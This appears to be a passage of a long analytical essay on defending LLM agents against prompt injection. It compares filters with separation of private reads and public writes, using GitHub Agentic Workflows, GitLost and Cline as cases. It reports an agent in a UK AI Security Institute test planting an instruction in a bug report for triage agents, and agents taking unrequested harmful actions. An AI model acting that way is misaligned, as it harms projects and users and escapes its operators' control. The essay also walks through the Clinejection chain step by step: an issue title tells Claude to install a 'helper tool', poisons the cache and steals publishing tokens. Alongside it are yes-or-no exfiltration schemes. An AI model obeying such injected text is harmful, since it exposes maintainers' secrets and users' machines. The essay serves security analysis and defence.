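Newer models do better, but they show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports on seven web-browsing agents and 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of the tasks. When the attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times, the attacks succeeded on 31% of the tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five.

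For Sonnet 5, the adaptive rate was 8% when the attacker wanted the agent to change something in an application and 41% when the attacker only wanted to affect its answer. The 41% figure is probably more relevant to an agent that posts its answers in public, though the attacks in the test weren't necessarily attempts to obtain private data.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. As defender, it resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% at the largest budget tested.

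Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a related defence, Progent, which applies rules to tool calls outside the model. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed specifically against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. That was only one hand-made attack, so a better one might still succeed. Progent also roughly halved the number of tasks the agent completed in two of the settings.

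Rules outside the model don't always stop more attacks than text-based defences do. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared both on two small open models, using fixed attacks. On the smaller model, a rule-based monitor let through 1.3% of attacks, while a detector combined with markers around untrusted text let through 12%. On the larger model, the monitor let through 7.7% and the detector with markers let through none. The paper also reports that persistent attackers always defeat text-based defences, but this result comes from a simulation that assumes such defences weaken with every attempt. The paper's measurements on the larger model contradict that assumption.

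### Small error rates and many attempts

If a filter catches a share *d* of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − *d*ⁿ. With 99% detection and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Attacks detected | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
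| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

False alarms are a problem because most issues are harmless. Suppose one issue in 10,000 contains an attack, and the filter catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless issues. Among 10,000 issues, it will raise about 100 false alarms and nearly always catch the one attack, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could flag no more than about one harmless issue in 10,000.

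The figure of one in 10,000 is an illustration, since nobody seems to have published the real frequency. How much the false alarms matter also depends on what happens to the flagged issues. If they wait for an employee to answer them, 100 out of 10,000 is little work. But someone who has to look for the attack among them may well stop reading carefully after the first few dozen, as users of Claude Code did with its permission requests.

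The Gray Swan competition shows that real attempts are far from independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, and 0.5% succeeded. If the attempts had been spread evenly, each with the same independent chance of success, about 7 scenarios would have had no successful attempt, but 24 had none. Participants probably put more effort into some scenarios than others, but the difference is large enough to suggest that some were much harder to break, and that more attempts of the same kind would have achieved little there.

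Dependence also helps the attacker, because a wording that has worked once is likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again, compared with about 1% of first attempts. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The formula therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who keeps varying an approach that doesn't work, and understates it when the attacker starts with a wording that has already succeeded.

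### Making attacks more expensive

Defenders of inspection can concede this but reply that a filter is used alongside other measures. An organisation can limit how many issues an account can open, log every attempt, retrain the filter on what it missed, and add more layers of defence. Each measure slows the attacker or makes discovery more likely, and most attackers will presumably look for an easier target.

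Rate limits should help against the automated search in Nasr's tests, which typically needed between 13 and 110 queries. However, an attacker can often practise elsewhere, because a public repository normally exposes its workflow file. He can copy the file into his own repository and try different wordings there, much as Noma did. The victim might then receive only one attempt. The company that runs the model could still notice the practice runs, so its logs are more useful here than the victim's. Logs also help an organisation replace a leaked password, but they can't undo the leak of a document.

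The evidence on retraining is mixed. Against Meta's SecAlign model, which was trained to resist injections, 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded, but 96% of the adaptive ones did. Newer general-purpose models have become more resistant, however. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

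Stacked layers have some good results too. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a test with 1,440 *jailbreaks*, prompts in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model. The researchers reworded each prompt for up to 20 rounds, until it no longer resembled the known attacks in the first layer's database. Of the reworded prompts, 16.1% got past the first layer, 3.3% got past the second, and 1.4% produced a forbidden answer. The original prompts produced one more often, 4.9% of the time, perhaps because the rewording also made the prompts less persuasive. But the attacker in this test was trying to beat only the first layer, and a more capable one would work against all of them at once. Nasr and colleagues say their attacks still succeeded against combined filters, though they give no separate figures for the combinations.

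Adding filters makes an attack much harder only if the filters fail for different reasons. Three independent filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%. But a polite request for a private README may get past all three for the same reason, since none of them has information showing that the file is private.

A convincing test of the defenders' reply would present each request twice in the same words, once from a stranger in public and once from an employee in private, and count both the leaks and the wrongful refusals. The private data would be ordinary prose. The attackers would include both paid people and software. They would know the defence and have hundreds of attempts to revise their attacks. The filters would run at settings that maintainers would leave on in practice.

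The best sign that a filter can recognise such requests would be an attack success rate that stops rising as the attacker's budget grows. *AttriGuard* reports a similar result on Gemini 2.5, where raising the limit from 200 queries to 500 helped attackers against earlier defences but not against AttriGuard. The case for inspection would be much stronger if other researchers reproduced that result with polite requests and newer models.

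Companies that run these agents could also publish how many injection attempts they detect and how many they later discover they missed. Even if attempts are independent, a tester would need to see about 30,000 fail in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 succeeds. That rate might be acceptable for an agent whose token covers only test files. If the token also covers customer records, an organisation would have to decide whether it can accept even one success.

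## What separation costs and which leaks it leaves open

An organisation that can't accept even one successful attack has to keep private reads and public writes apart, which makes some useful work slower or impossible. This most affects jobs in which an agent has to consult something private to write a public answer. Meta concedes that some uses people want will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background jobs in which asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

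### Work that needs both halves

Customer support can continue mostly unchanged under separation. Oso, a company that sells access-control software, describes a support agent that takes questions from anyone on the internet and can look up account details and order histories. Although this seems to be a clear breach of Meta's rule, a customer who asks about his own order is entitled to the answer. The agent can still do nearly all its work if its credential covers only that customer's records and its reply goes only to him, so the credential has to be tied to the customer rather than the agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, because a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions it authorises.

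Sorting public bug reports is harder. Suppose a user reports a crash whose cause lies in a private library. Only a private session can find the cause, but it isn't allowed to post the explanation. It could return one of a few fixed answers, such as "known fault" or "fixed in the next version", which would tell the user what to expect but not how to work around the problem. An employee would have to read the diagnosis and decide how much of it to publish before the user could get a workaround.

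Maintainers usually repair a security weakness in private and announce it on an agreed day, so that attackers don't learn of it before users can update. A public agent without access to the private work has no record that the weakness is secret. If a stranger asks about odd behaviour in the affected public code, the agent may help them find the weakness.

| Task | Separate sessions | Fixed-format hand-over | Human approval |
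|---|---|---|---|
| Support reply about the customer's own order | Preserve nearly all of it, with a credential for that customer only | Rarely necessary | Too slow for routine questions |
| Public bug report with a private cause | Lose the diagnosis | Preserves the verdict but not the explanation | Preserves both, but takes an employee's time |
| Coordinated security fix | Protect the private work, but the public agent may discuss the weakness unknowingly | Preserves the version number and date | Preserves the full announcement, which people would review anyway |

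Nobody seems to have counted how many real jobs need both halves, so the total cost is hard to judge.

### How separated sessions can still leak

Most of these remedies pass something from one session to another, and an attacker's text can pass with it. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to running agents on a public repository, recommends a triage agent that reads everything strangers write and can only add labels and comments. Other agents, which may change code, read only content at the "approved" level or above. Unlike a label from a fixed list, a comment can repeat a stranger's request in the triage agent's words. GitHub counts its own automation account, github-actions, as approved, so if the triage agent's comments appear under that account, as comments from GitHub's automation normally do, the request can reach the agents that may change code with a higher trust level than it started with.

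Free text can also carry instructions between agents that have no shared plan. Willison reports that Håkon Måløy attacked Microsoft's Copilot for Word by hiding instructions in a document. When somebody used that document as source material for a new one, Copilot could copy the instructions into it. The new document could then affect the next one, even after the original was gone.

Memory connects sessions in the same way. Meta's rule lets an agent start afresh in a new session, but many agents load saved notes when they start. If a private session saves a fact about testlocal and a public session loads it, the public session has private data without opening a private file. The details that Ayush Paul got Claude to spell out came from its memories of earlier chats. A stranger's instruction can also pass through memory from a public session to a private one. A security blogger commenting on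 Meta's rule asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. He guesses not, but thinks it will matter for agents that keep a permanent notepad.

Other leaks use a write path that the designer didn't recognise as one. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an office agent, could email its own user without approval. No outsider reads that inbox, but the emails could contain images from outside sites, and Willison explains that opening such an email could send an attacker a link for downloading the user's files. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of sites, but the list included Anthropic's own service. The security company PromptArmor got the agent to upload files there with the attacker's key, which put them in the attacker's account. The permitted sites for Google's programming tool Antigravity included webhook.site, where anyone can set up an address and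 read whatever arrives there.

Simple configuration mistakes also cause leaks. In an example from GitHub's guide, an agent is allowed to read every repository in its organisation. This keeps the agent out of other organisations' repositories, but in Noma's setup it would have let the agent read testlocal.

Labelling tools correctly is also a lot of work. Willison (2025) describes a scheme by Tim Kellogg that marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted text and blue if it can take a critical action, and keeps red and blue tools apart. Kellogg used a language model to label about 200 tools. If each label independently had a 99% chance of being correct, about two would be wrong on average, and the chance of getting all 200 right would be about 13%.

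### One bit at a time

A yes-or-no answer is the least information a private session can usefully pass on, but an attacker can still assemble a secret from many such answers, as with mosaic prompts. Suppose the session may return only "yes" or "no", and a public agent posts each answer. A stranger who can choose the questions can find a salary by asking whether it is above $65,536 and then halving the remaining range with each question. With *n* answers, he can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities.

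GitHub's guide shows a rate limit of five runs an hour for each user. At that rate, one account would need:

| Secret | Yes-or-no answers needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company plans a merger | 1 | Immediate |
| A salary below $131,072, to the dollar | 17 | About 3½ hours |
| A nine-digit account number | 30 | 6 hours |
| A random 128-bit key | 128 | About 26 hours |
| A 10,000-character file | 80,000 | Nearly 2 years |

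So a yes-or-no limit protects documents quite well but short secrets badly. An attacker with ten accounts could also extract data ten times as fast as with one. Each click in Paul's attack chose among 26 letters and so released up to 4.7 bits, compared with at most one bit for a yes-or-no answer. He could get a ten-letter name in 10 clicks, where yes-or-no answers would take about 47.

The agent's errors slow the attacker but don't stop him. If the agent answers wrongly with probability *p*, independently each time, each answer conveys at most 1 − H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). If one answer in ten is wrong, the limit is about 0.53 bits, so the salary would take roughly 32 answers instead of 17.

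Restricting the question helps more than restricting the answer. If the private session only answers "Has the team already fixed this fault?", nobody can use it to look up a salary. A stranger could still submit a list of suspected faults and learn which ones the company hasn't fixed, so the operator has to be willing to publish every possible answer. Someone also has to count the answers given across sessions and accounts, because a new session has no record of earlier ones.

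### Clinejection

In early 2026, the programming agent Cline suffered an attack that appears to have crossed between two workflows with different permissions. The company behind Cline had added a GitHub workflow in December 2025 in which Claude answered new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and the workflow pasted the issue's title directly into the model's instructions. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how a title could lead to a compromised release:

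1. The title tells Claude to install a "helper tool" before continuing. The installation runs the attacker's own program on the machine that handles the workflow.
2. The program fills the repository's *cache*, a store of files that workflows keep to save time, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub then deletes the older, legitimate files.
3. The program puts altered files in their place.
4. At about two in the morning, a separate workflow that publishes Cline's nightly version loads the altered files. The attacker's code now runs alongside the tokens for publishing Cline, and can send them out.

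Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, using his own Anthropic account, and Claude complied every time. He explains how the later steps would work but doesn't describe running the whole chain against Cline.

According to Rizwan (2026) in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, the triage workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues but not change code. The publishing workflow had the valuable tokens but didn't read issues. Every workflow in a repository can use the same cache, so the two were not properly separated, although they would have looked that way on a list of permissions.

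Khan reported the problem on January 1 and got no useful reply. After he published it on February 9, Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes Cline's command-line program. Cline's staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On February 17, somebody used that token to publish a version of the program that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent.

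That version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. The damage was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs also rated the impact as low, partly because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

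It isn't certain that the attacker got the token through an issue title. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed the method, while *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that somebody found Khan's test material before he published it and used the same injection. Khan found signs of cache tampering between January 31 and February 3 and considers the triage workflow the most obvious way in. The route he describes was open for seven weeks.

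### Damage without a leak

Blocking exfiltration probably wouldn't have been enough to stop the attacker in Khan's chain, even though he steals tokens. Once his code ran inside the publishing workflow, he could have altered the nightly version there without sending a secret anywhere. Developers who installed it would have run his code on their own computers.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) at first praised Meta's rule for covering this sort of harm, which his own lethal trifecta leaves out. He then added an objection to the post. Meta's diagram marks an agent as "safe" if it reads untrusted text and can change state but has no access to private data or sensitive systems. Willison says "that's not right", because that combination can do harm on its own. He also regrets that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

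Cline's triage agent comes close to being such a pair. It read strangers' text and could run commands, and the only secret it could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's service. Meta's rule does cover this agent, because the shared cache gave it access to a sensitive system and so it had all three properties. But it took a specialist in GitHub's cache to notice that, and a developer applying the rule in December would probably have counted two.

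Kellogg's colours avoid this difficulty by forbidding untrusted text and critical actions in the same session, whether or not private data is involved. An agent could still comment on issues if its operator is willing to let strangers influence the comments, but it couldn't run shell commands. Rizwan reaches the same view, writing that giving a shell to a model that reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline now says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell.

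Attacks on such agents may not need a human author. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 mistook a real project for part of its exercise. According to Willison, it hid an instruction in a bug report telling any triage agent to run a setup script, but the attempt failed.

### The person in the middle

When a task needs both private data and a public answer, defenders of separation usually have a person approve what passes between the two sessions. The protection depends on what that person sees. The comment in Noma's run, for example, gave no sign that testlocal was private. A useful approval screen would show where each passage came from, who would be able to read it, and the full address of every link and image. A reviewer who sees only the displayed text can't tell what data an address contains.

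How well human approval works also depends on how often the reviewer has to decide. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the rate fell as sessions went on. Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% independently would together catch about 25%, but real reviewers probably miss many of the same things. In Anthropic's data on ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. People reject plans for many reasons, including wanting something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger. It does suggest that people read when a decision is infrequent and matters to them.

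Many users also turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Users can therefore remove a separation that depends on approvals without intending to.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The comparison is rather weak, because a model graded the sessions and people may choose manual approval for different kinds of work.

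These figures come from programmers approving commands, often dozens in a session. Checking three draft replies a day for confidential material is a different task, and there seem to be no published measurements of how well people do it. A company could test its own reviewers by occasionally adding a harmless private sentence to a draft.

Meta hopes that oversight agents will eventually take over some approvals. That would put content inspection between the private reads and the public writes. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped across 128 ambiguous server-administration scenarios. Many of these were file edits, which auto mode doesn't send to its classifier. The scenarios were probably harder than everyday work, but a model that approves public releases would face ambiguous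 cases fairly often.

### Can anyone list the failures in advance?

Defenders of separation can accept all of this and still argue that its failures are easier to find and fix than a filter's. An organisation can list its tokens, permitted sites, shared stores and hand-overs and check each one, but nobody can list all the wordings that might get past a filter. Once the organisation closes a gap, it stays closed however the next attacker words a request.

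An attack that Johann Rehberger published in August 2026 supports the point about filters. He got Claude Code to unpack an archive and run a harmless-looking program. The program loaded a standard component, which then loaded the attacker's code from a file in the archive with the same name as another standard component. Rehberger says this worked against auto mode 80% of the time. A commenter pointed out to Willison that the model never followed a malicious instruction, so there was no suspicious wording to find. In a few runs, Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

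A filter's failure rate can at least be estimated. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to try to get a secret out of his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, by emailing it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would be below about one in 2,000, with 95% confidence. But the assistant had explicit orders never to reveal that secret, so the result is weak evidence of how it would respond to a polite request for an ordinary file.

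The claim that separation's remaining leaks can be listed is only partly true, because the list changes. Cline could have found its weakness, since GitHub's cache had worked this way for years, Khan had released a tool for exploiting it, and another security company, Aikido, had described the same mistake in triage workflows. But in November 2025 GitHub began deleting old cache files as soon as the cache reached its limit instead of once a day, which made the attack much faster even though Cline had changed nothing.

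Audits have a similar limit. GitHub's tools can list every run in which the integrity filter removed something, but that record covers only data that passed through the filter, which excludes the cache. npm's management page showed Cline incorrect information about its tokens, and Cline has since started testing whether an old token still works instead of relying on the page. It could also compare every published version of its program with the source code, file by file, which is a more exact check than any available to the owner of a filter.

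An organisation can test for leaks by putting a unique, meaningless phrase in a private repository, letting testers try to get it into a public place, and then searching for it. The search can reveal a route nobody had listed, but it will miss one that carries only a paraphrase or a yes-or-no answer.

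## Who should set the boundary: the platform or the workflow's author?

GitLost led to disagreement over who should have closed the route from the private repository to the public issue. SecurityWeek reported a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, which would be GitHub's responsibility to fix. Expert Insights instead described a misconfigured workflow, which would mean that Noma had mostly demonstrated its own mistake.

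### The argument over the token

Noma's critics pointed out that an agent in a public repository can't normally read private ones. In June, a month before GitLost, GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* said "Not by default" under the question of whether agents could read other repositories. A workflow's author first had to create a personal access token that covered those repositories, then add it to the workflow. Noma had evidently done both. It could have kept the broad token and still blocked the read by naming a single permitted repository in the workflow's settings, as GitHub does in its example.

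The critics' best argument is that GitHub can't tell whether a token was provided by mistake or on purpose. For example, a company may want its public agent to check whether a private library already contains a fix. When the product entered public preview on 11 June, GitHub (2026) quoted Alex Devka of Carvana praising it for changes that span several repositories. A platform that refused every risky combination would also block some customers who understood the risk.

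The critics also said, less convincingly, that Noma had ignored GitHub's documented advice to limit an agent's access to repositories. At the end of May, GitHub's guide to the agent's reading tools recommended a fine-grained token, which an author can restrict to chosen repositories. But its instructions for creating one listed "specific repos" and "All repositories" without recommending either, and the workflow setting that limits repositories defaulted to every repository the token could reach.

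The guide also described a shortcut. If an author stored the token under a particular name, the agent's tools would use it even though the workflow never mentioned it. A colleague who reviewed only the workflow file could not have known that the agent could read private repositories.

Noma replied that an agent shouldn't be able to leak private data silently. I think this is the stronger position, because letting the agent read a private repository and letting it answer in public can each look reasonable to the workflow's author, and only the combination is dangerous. GitHub can notice the combination because it knows which repository is private. It had also described this kind of leak in its own security account in March.

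Noma proposed a warning in the documentation, which does much less than Noma's own argument calls for. A warning works only if the workflow's author reads it and remembers it when creating a token. Levi and his colleagues say GitLost can't be fixed in code. That may be true of the model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions, but code can compare the visibility of two repositories and block a leak between them.

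### GitHub's private-to-public control

On 12 July, less than a week after Noma published GitLost, GitHub merged *feat* (2026), a code change that lets authors put `private-to-public-flows: allow` in a workflow's settings. The name sounds as if GitHub had loosened its rules, but the setting is an exemption from two protections. One limits the agent's reads to public repositories. The other checks the visibility of the place the agent is about to write to. An author can lift both, or exempt named tool servers from the second:

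| What the author writes | Reads limited to public repositories | Destination check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | On | On |
| A list of tool servers | On | Off for the listed servers |
| `allow` | Off | Off |

Both protections are therefore on unless the author opts out. The read limit presumably applies only to workflows in public repositories, since an agent in a private repository could not otherwise read its own files. Authors can compile a workflow in *strict mode*, which rejects `allow` but accepts a list.

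As the change describes them, either the read limit or the destination check should have stopped Noma's run. The read limit would have refused the request for testlocal's README, as would a token that covered only poc. If the agent had obtained the file anyway, the destination check should have blocked the comment because the issue was public.

It is less clear when the protections took effect. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* sets the rules for the program that carries tool calls between the agent and its tools. Version 1.14.0, which dates from May or earlier, had no such control in its rules for what the agent may read. In June GitHub still said that it tracked private data without blocking leaks. The July change cites version 1.15.0 as already including the control, so GitHub must have added it to the specification between those two versions.

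The dates make it plausible that GitHub made the July change in response to Noma, but they are equally consistent with GitHub having planned the change before it knew of the attack. The description of the change doesn't mention GitLost. It gives a technical reason for the change, that the compiler (the program that turns an author's settings into a runnable job) still ignored an option that the specification defined.

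GitHub's Copilot agent wrote the code, and an automated review found several faults before the merge. In the first version, `allow` lifted the read limit but left the destination check on, which was an error on the safe side. That version also accepted names of tool servers the workflow didn't have, so an author who misspelled an exemption would have received no error message.

The dates also help explain why accounts differ on whether GitHub changed its documentation. Early coverage of Levi's work reported that GitHub had not documented the flaw. The change on 12 July then added a section to the tools guide on the two forms of the exemption and their security implications. This revision, made after GitLost, explains a control but isn't the warning about the attack that Noma had asked for.

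Elsewhere, GitHub's wording became slightly less cautious. By September, its answer to the question about reading other repositories began with "Yes" instead of "Not by default". The answer still said that the agent needed a token, but didn't mention the new control. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations*, from July, was more helpful. For work across repositories, it recommends GitHub Apps over personal tokens. GitHub Apps are separate identities for software, with their own permissions.

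### What the general release leaves to authors

Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub took the product out of preview on 28 October. It is now available for every repository on github.com, including those on the free plan. Many new users will probably know less about tokens than the people who tried the preview, so the default settings matter more than they did in July.

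According to GitHub's FAQ, by default the agent's job receives none of the repository's secrets, and a firewall blocks connections to sites the author hasn't approved. Writes go through safe outputs, which the author can bypass.

The first is to give the agent's own job direct write permissions. The agent can then post a comment without waiting for the detection model or the separate job that removes secrets.

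The second is to add a *custom job*, an ordinary program that runs alongside the agent with whatever credentials the author gives it. For example, it might copy the agent's daily summary to a public web page. If the summary contains something from a private repository, the safe-outputs rules may not stop the job from publishing it. The private-to-public control probably wouldn't either, because it operates on the agent's tool calls and the job publishes the page without one.

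GitHub warns that both arrangements are outside the safe-output limits. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reasonably concludes that the protections depend on how each workflow is configured.

Workflow authors also decide what happens when a check fails. In the discussion of the July change, *feat* includes a notice from one of GitHub's own agents, which had proposed a further code change. The detection engine had failed to produce a verdict, but the workflow was set to warn about problems rather than block them, so it opened the pull request anyway and asked for a manual review. That setting is reasonable for a proposed code change, which does nothing until a maintainer accepts it, but it would be a poor choice for public comments, which strangers can read before a reviewer does.

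Some defaults can't be kept in the workflows that most need protection. In March, GitHub announced in its *Weekly Update* (2026) that agents in public repositories would automatically see only content at the "approved" level or above. An agent that answers strangers can't work under that rule, so GitHub tells workflow authors to lower the level to "none" in such cases, which turns the filter off for the agents that read the most text from strangers.

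Noma's issue reached its agent despite the March default. Noma may have lowered the level, or the workflow may have copied the issue straight into the agent's instructions. Or the account that opened the issue may have belonged to Noma's organisation and so counted as approved.

The limit on private reads is more likely to stay on, because the workflow's author has little reason to write `allow`. Most questions in a public issue are about public code, so an agent can answer them without reading private data.

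GitHub leaves it entirely to authors to set up other boundaries. An author can make the safe-outputs job wait until a named reviewer approves it, and GitHub's systems enforce the wait so the agent can't skip it. GitHub also advises authors not to let trusted and untrusted runs share a cache that both can write to. Khan's attack on Cline used such a cache.

### Defaults on other platforms

Other companies also have to decide whether to turn a safeguard on by default. The table compares settings by what happens if the user does nothing.

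| Setting | If the user does nothing | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Private-to-public control in GitHub Agentic Workflows | On | Compares the visibility of repositories |
| Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code | On for most individual and team subscribers | A model judges each action |
| Assisted permissions in GitHub Copilot | Off | A model judges each request for permission |
| Lockdown Mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT | Off | Limits outgoing network requests |

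Like GitHub's control, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a form of architectural separation, but it is optional. The people who switch it on presumably already worry about prompt injection, while those who have never heard of the problem remain unprotected. OpenAI has a fair reason not to impose it on everyone, since restricting network access makes an assistant less useful, and many people use ChatGPT mainly for answers from the web.

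ChatGPT also differs from an issue-answering agent in who reads the reply. A ChatGPT reply normally goes to the user, so private data leaks only if it escapes by another route, such as a web request. An agent on a public issue posts every answer where strangers can read it. A strict default is easier to justify for that agent, because it publishes routinely and no user is watching.

GitHub (2026) made a different choice for Copilot, its programming assistant. Users can opt in to content inspection by selecting the assisted-permissions mode, released on 26 October. In this mode, a language model evaluates each request to run a command, open a file path or visit a web address. Requests that the model classifies as clearly safe go ahead, and the user has to approve the others. GitHub relies on fixed rules for an agent that runs unattended in a public repository, and offers a model's judgment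 when a programmer is there to answer questions. That seems sensible, provided the programmer reads the requests that need approval.

### What a default changes when authors make mistakes

Before GitHub added the control, an author could make it possible for a public agent to leak private data just by mistakenly giving it a token for the whole organisation. With the control on, the author would also have to write an exemption.

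Suppose 1,000 workflows answer public issues and 100 of them have tokens that cover private repositories. Without the control, all 100 could leak private data. If 10 of the 100 authors write `allow`, the control reduces that number to 10. If 60 do, perhaps because someone on a forum recommended it as a quick fix for an error message, the control reduces it only to 60.

Neither figure is an estimate. There seems to be no reliable count of how many agents hold broad credentials, or how many of those also read text from strangers. Indirect evidence suggests that broad tokens aren't rare. In a series about its own agents, GitHub describes one that reports on the health of dozens of repositories. GitHub notes that reading across repositories "needs organization-level tokens". Such an agent may never answer a stranger, but once an organisation has such a token, reusing it for a public workflow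 is less work than creating another.

Authors may also misjudge how much of its access an agent will use. GitHub's weekly update from March describes an agent that sorts new issues in a single repository. The agent had searched for repositories 131 times over its recent runs, and GitHub said it wasn't sure why. Nobody had attacked the agent. An author who expected it to look only at the issue it was sorting might have seen no need to restrict its token.

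A platform can also reduce mistakes by making the narrow credential easier to obtain. *GitHub Narrows App Permissions to Pull Teams Off Classic PATs* (Smith, 2026) reports that on 13 October GitHub added narrower permissions for GitHub Apps, relaxed a rule that had restricted repository administrators from installing them, and made it easier to move users to tokens that expire. (A classic PAT is an older kind of personal access token, which an owner can't restrict to selected repositories.) These changes help workflow authors who would choose the safer credential if it were less trouble.

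An author can still turn the control off for convenience, and many might, given how often Claude Code's users bypass its permission checks. But an exemption is easier to find than an overly broad token, because the workflow file shows the exemption but not the token's scope. An organisation can search all its workflows for `private-to-public-flows` in a few seconds and ask each author for a reason. If it also requires strict mode, its authors can't use the blanket exemption.

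On this evidence, the platform should block the flow by default, because it has the information to recognise it and the author may not think of it. The author should have to ask for an exception in writing, and the organisation should be able to refuse. The author would still be responsible for anything GitHub can't determine from a repository's visibility, such as what a custom job publishes, or whether an employee has pasted a confidential plan into a public file.
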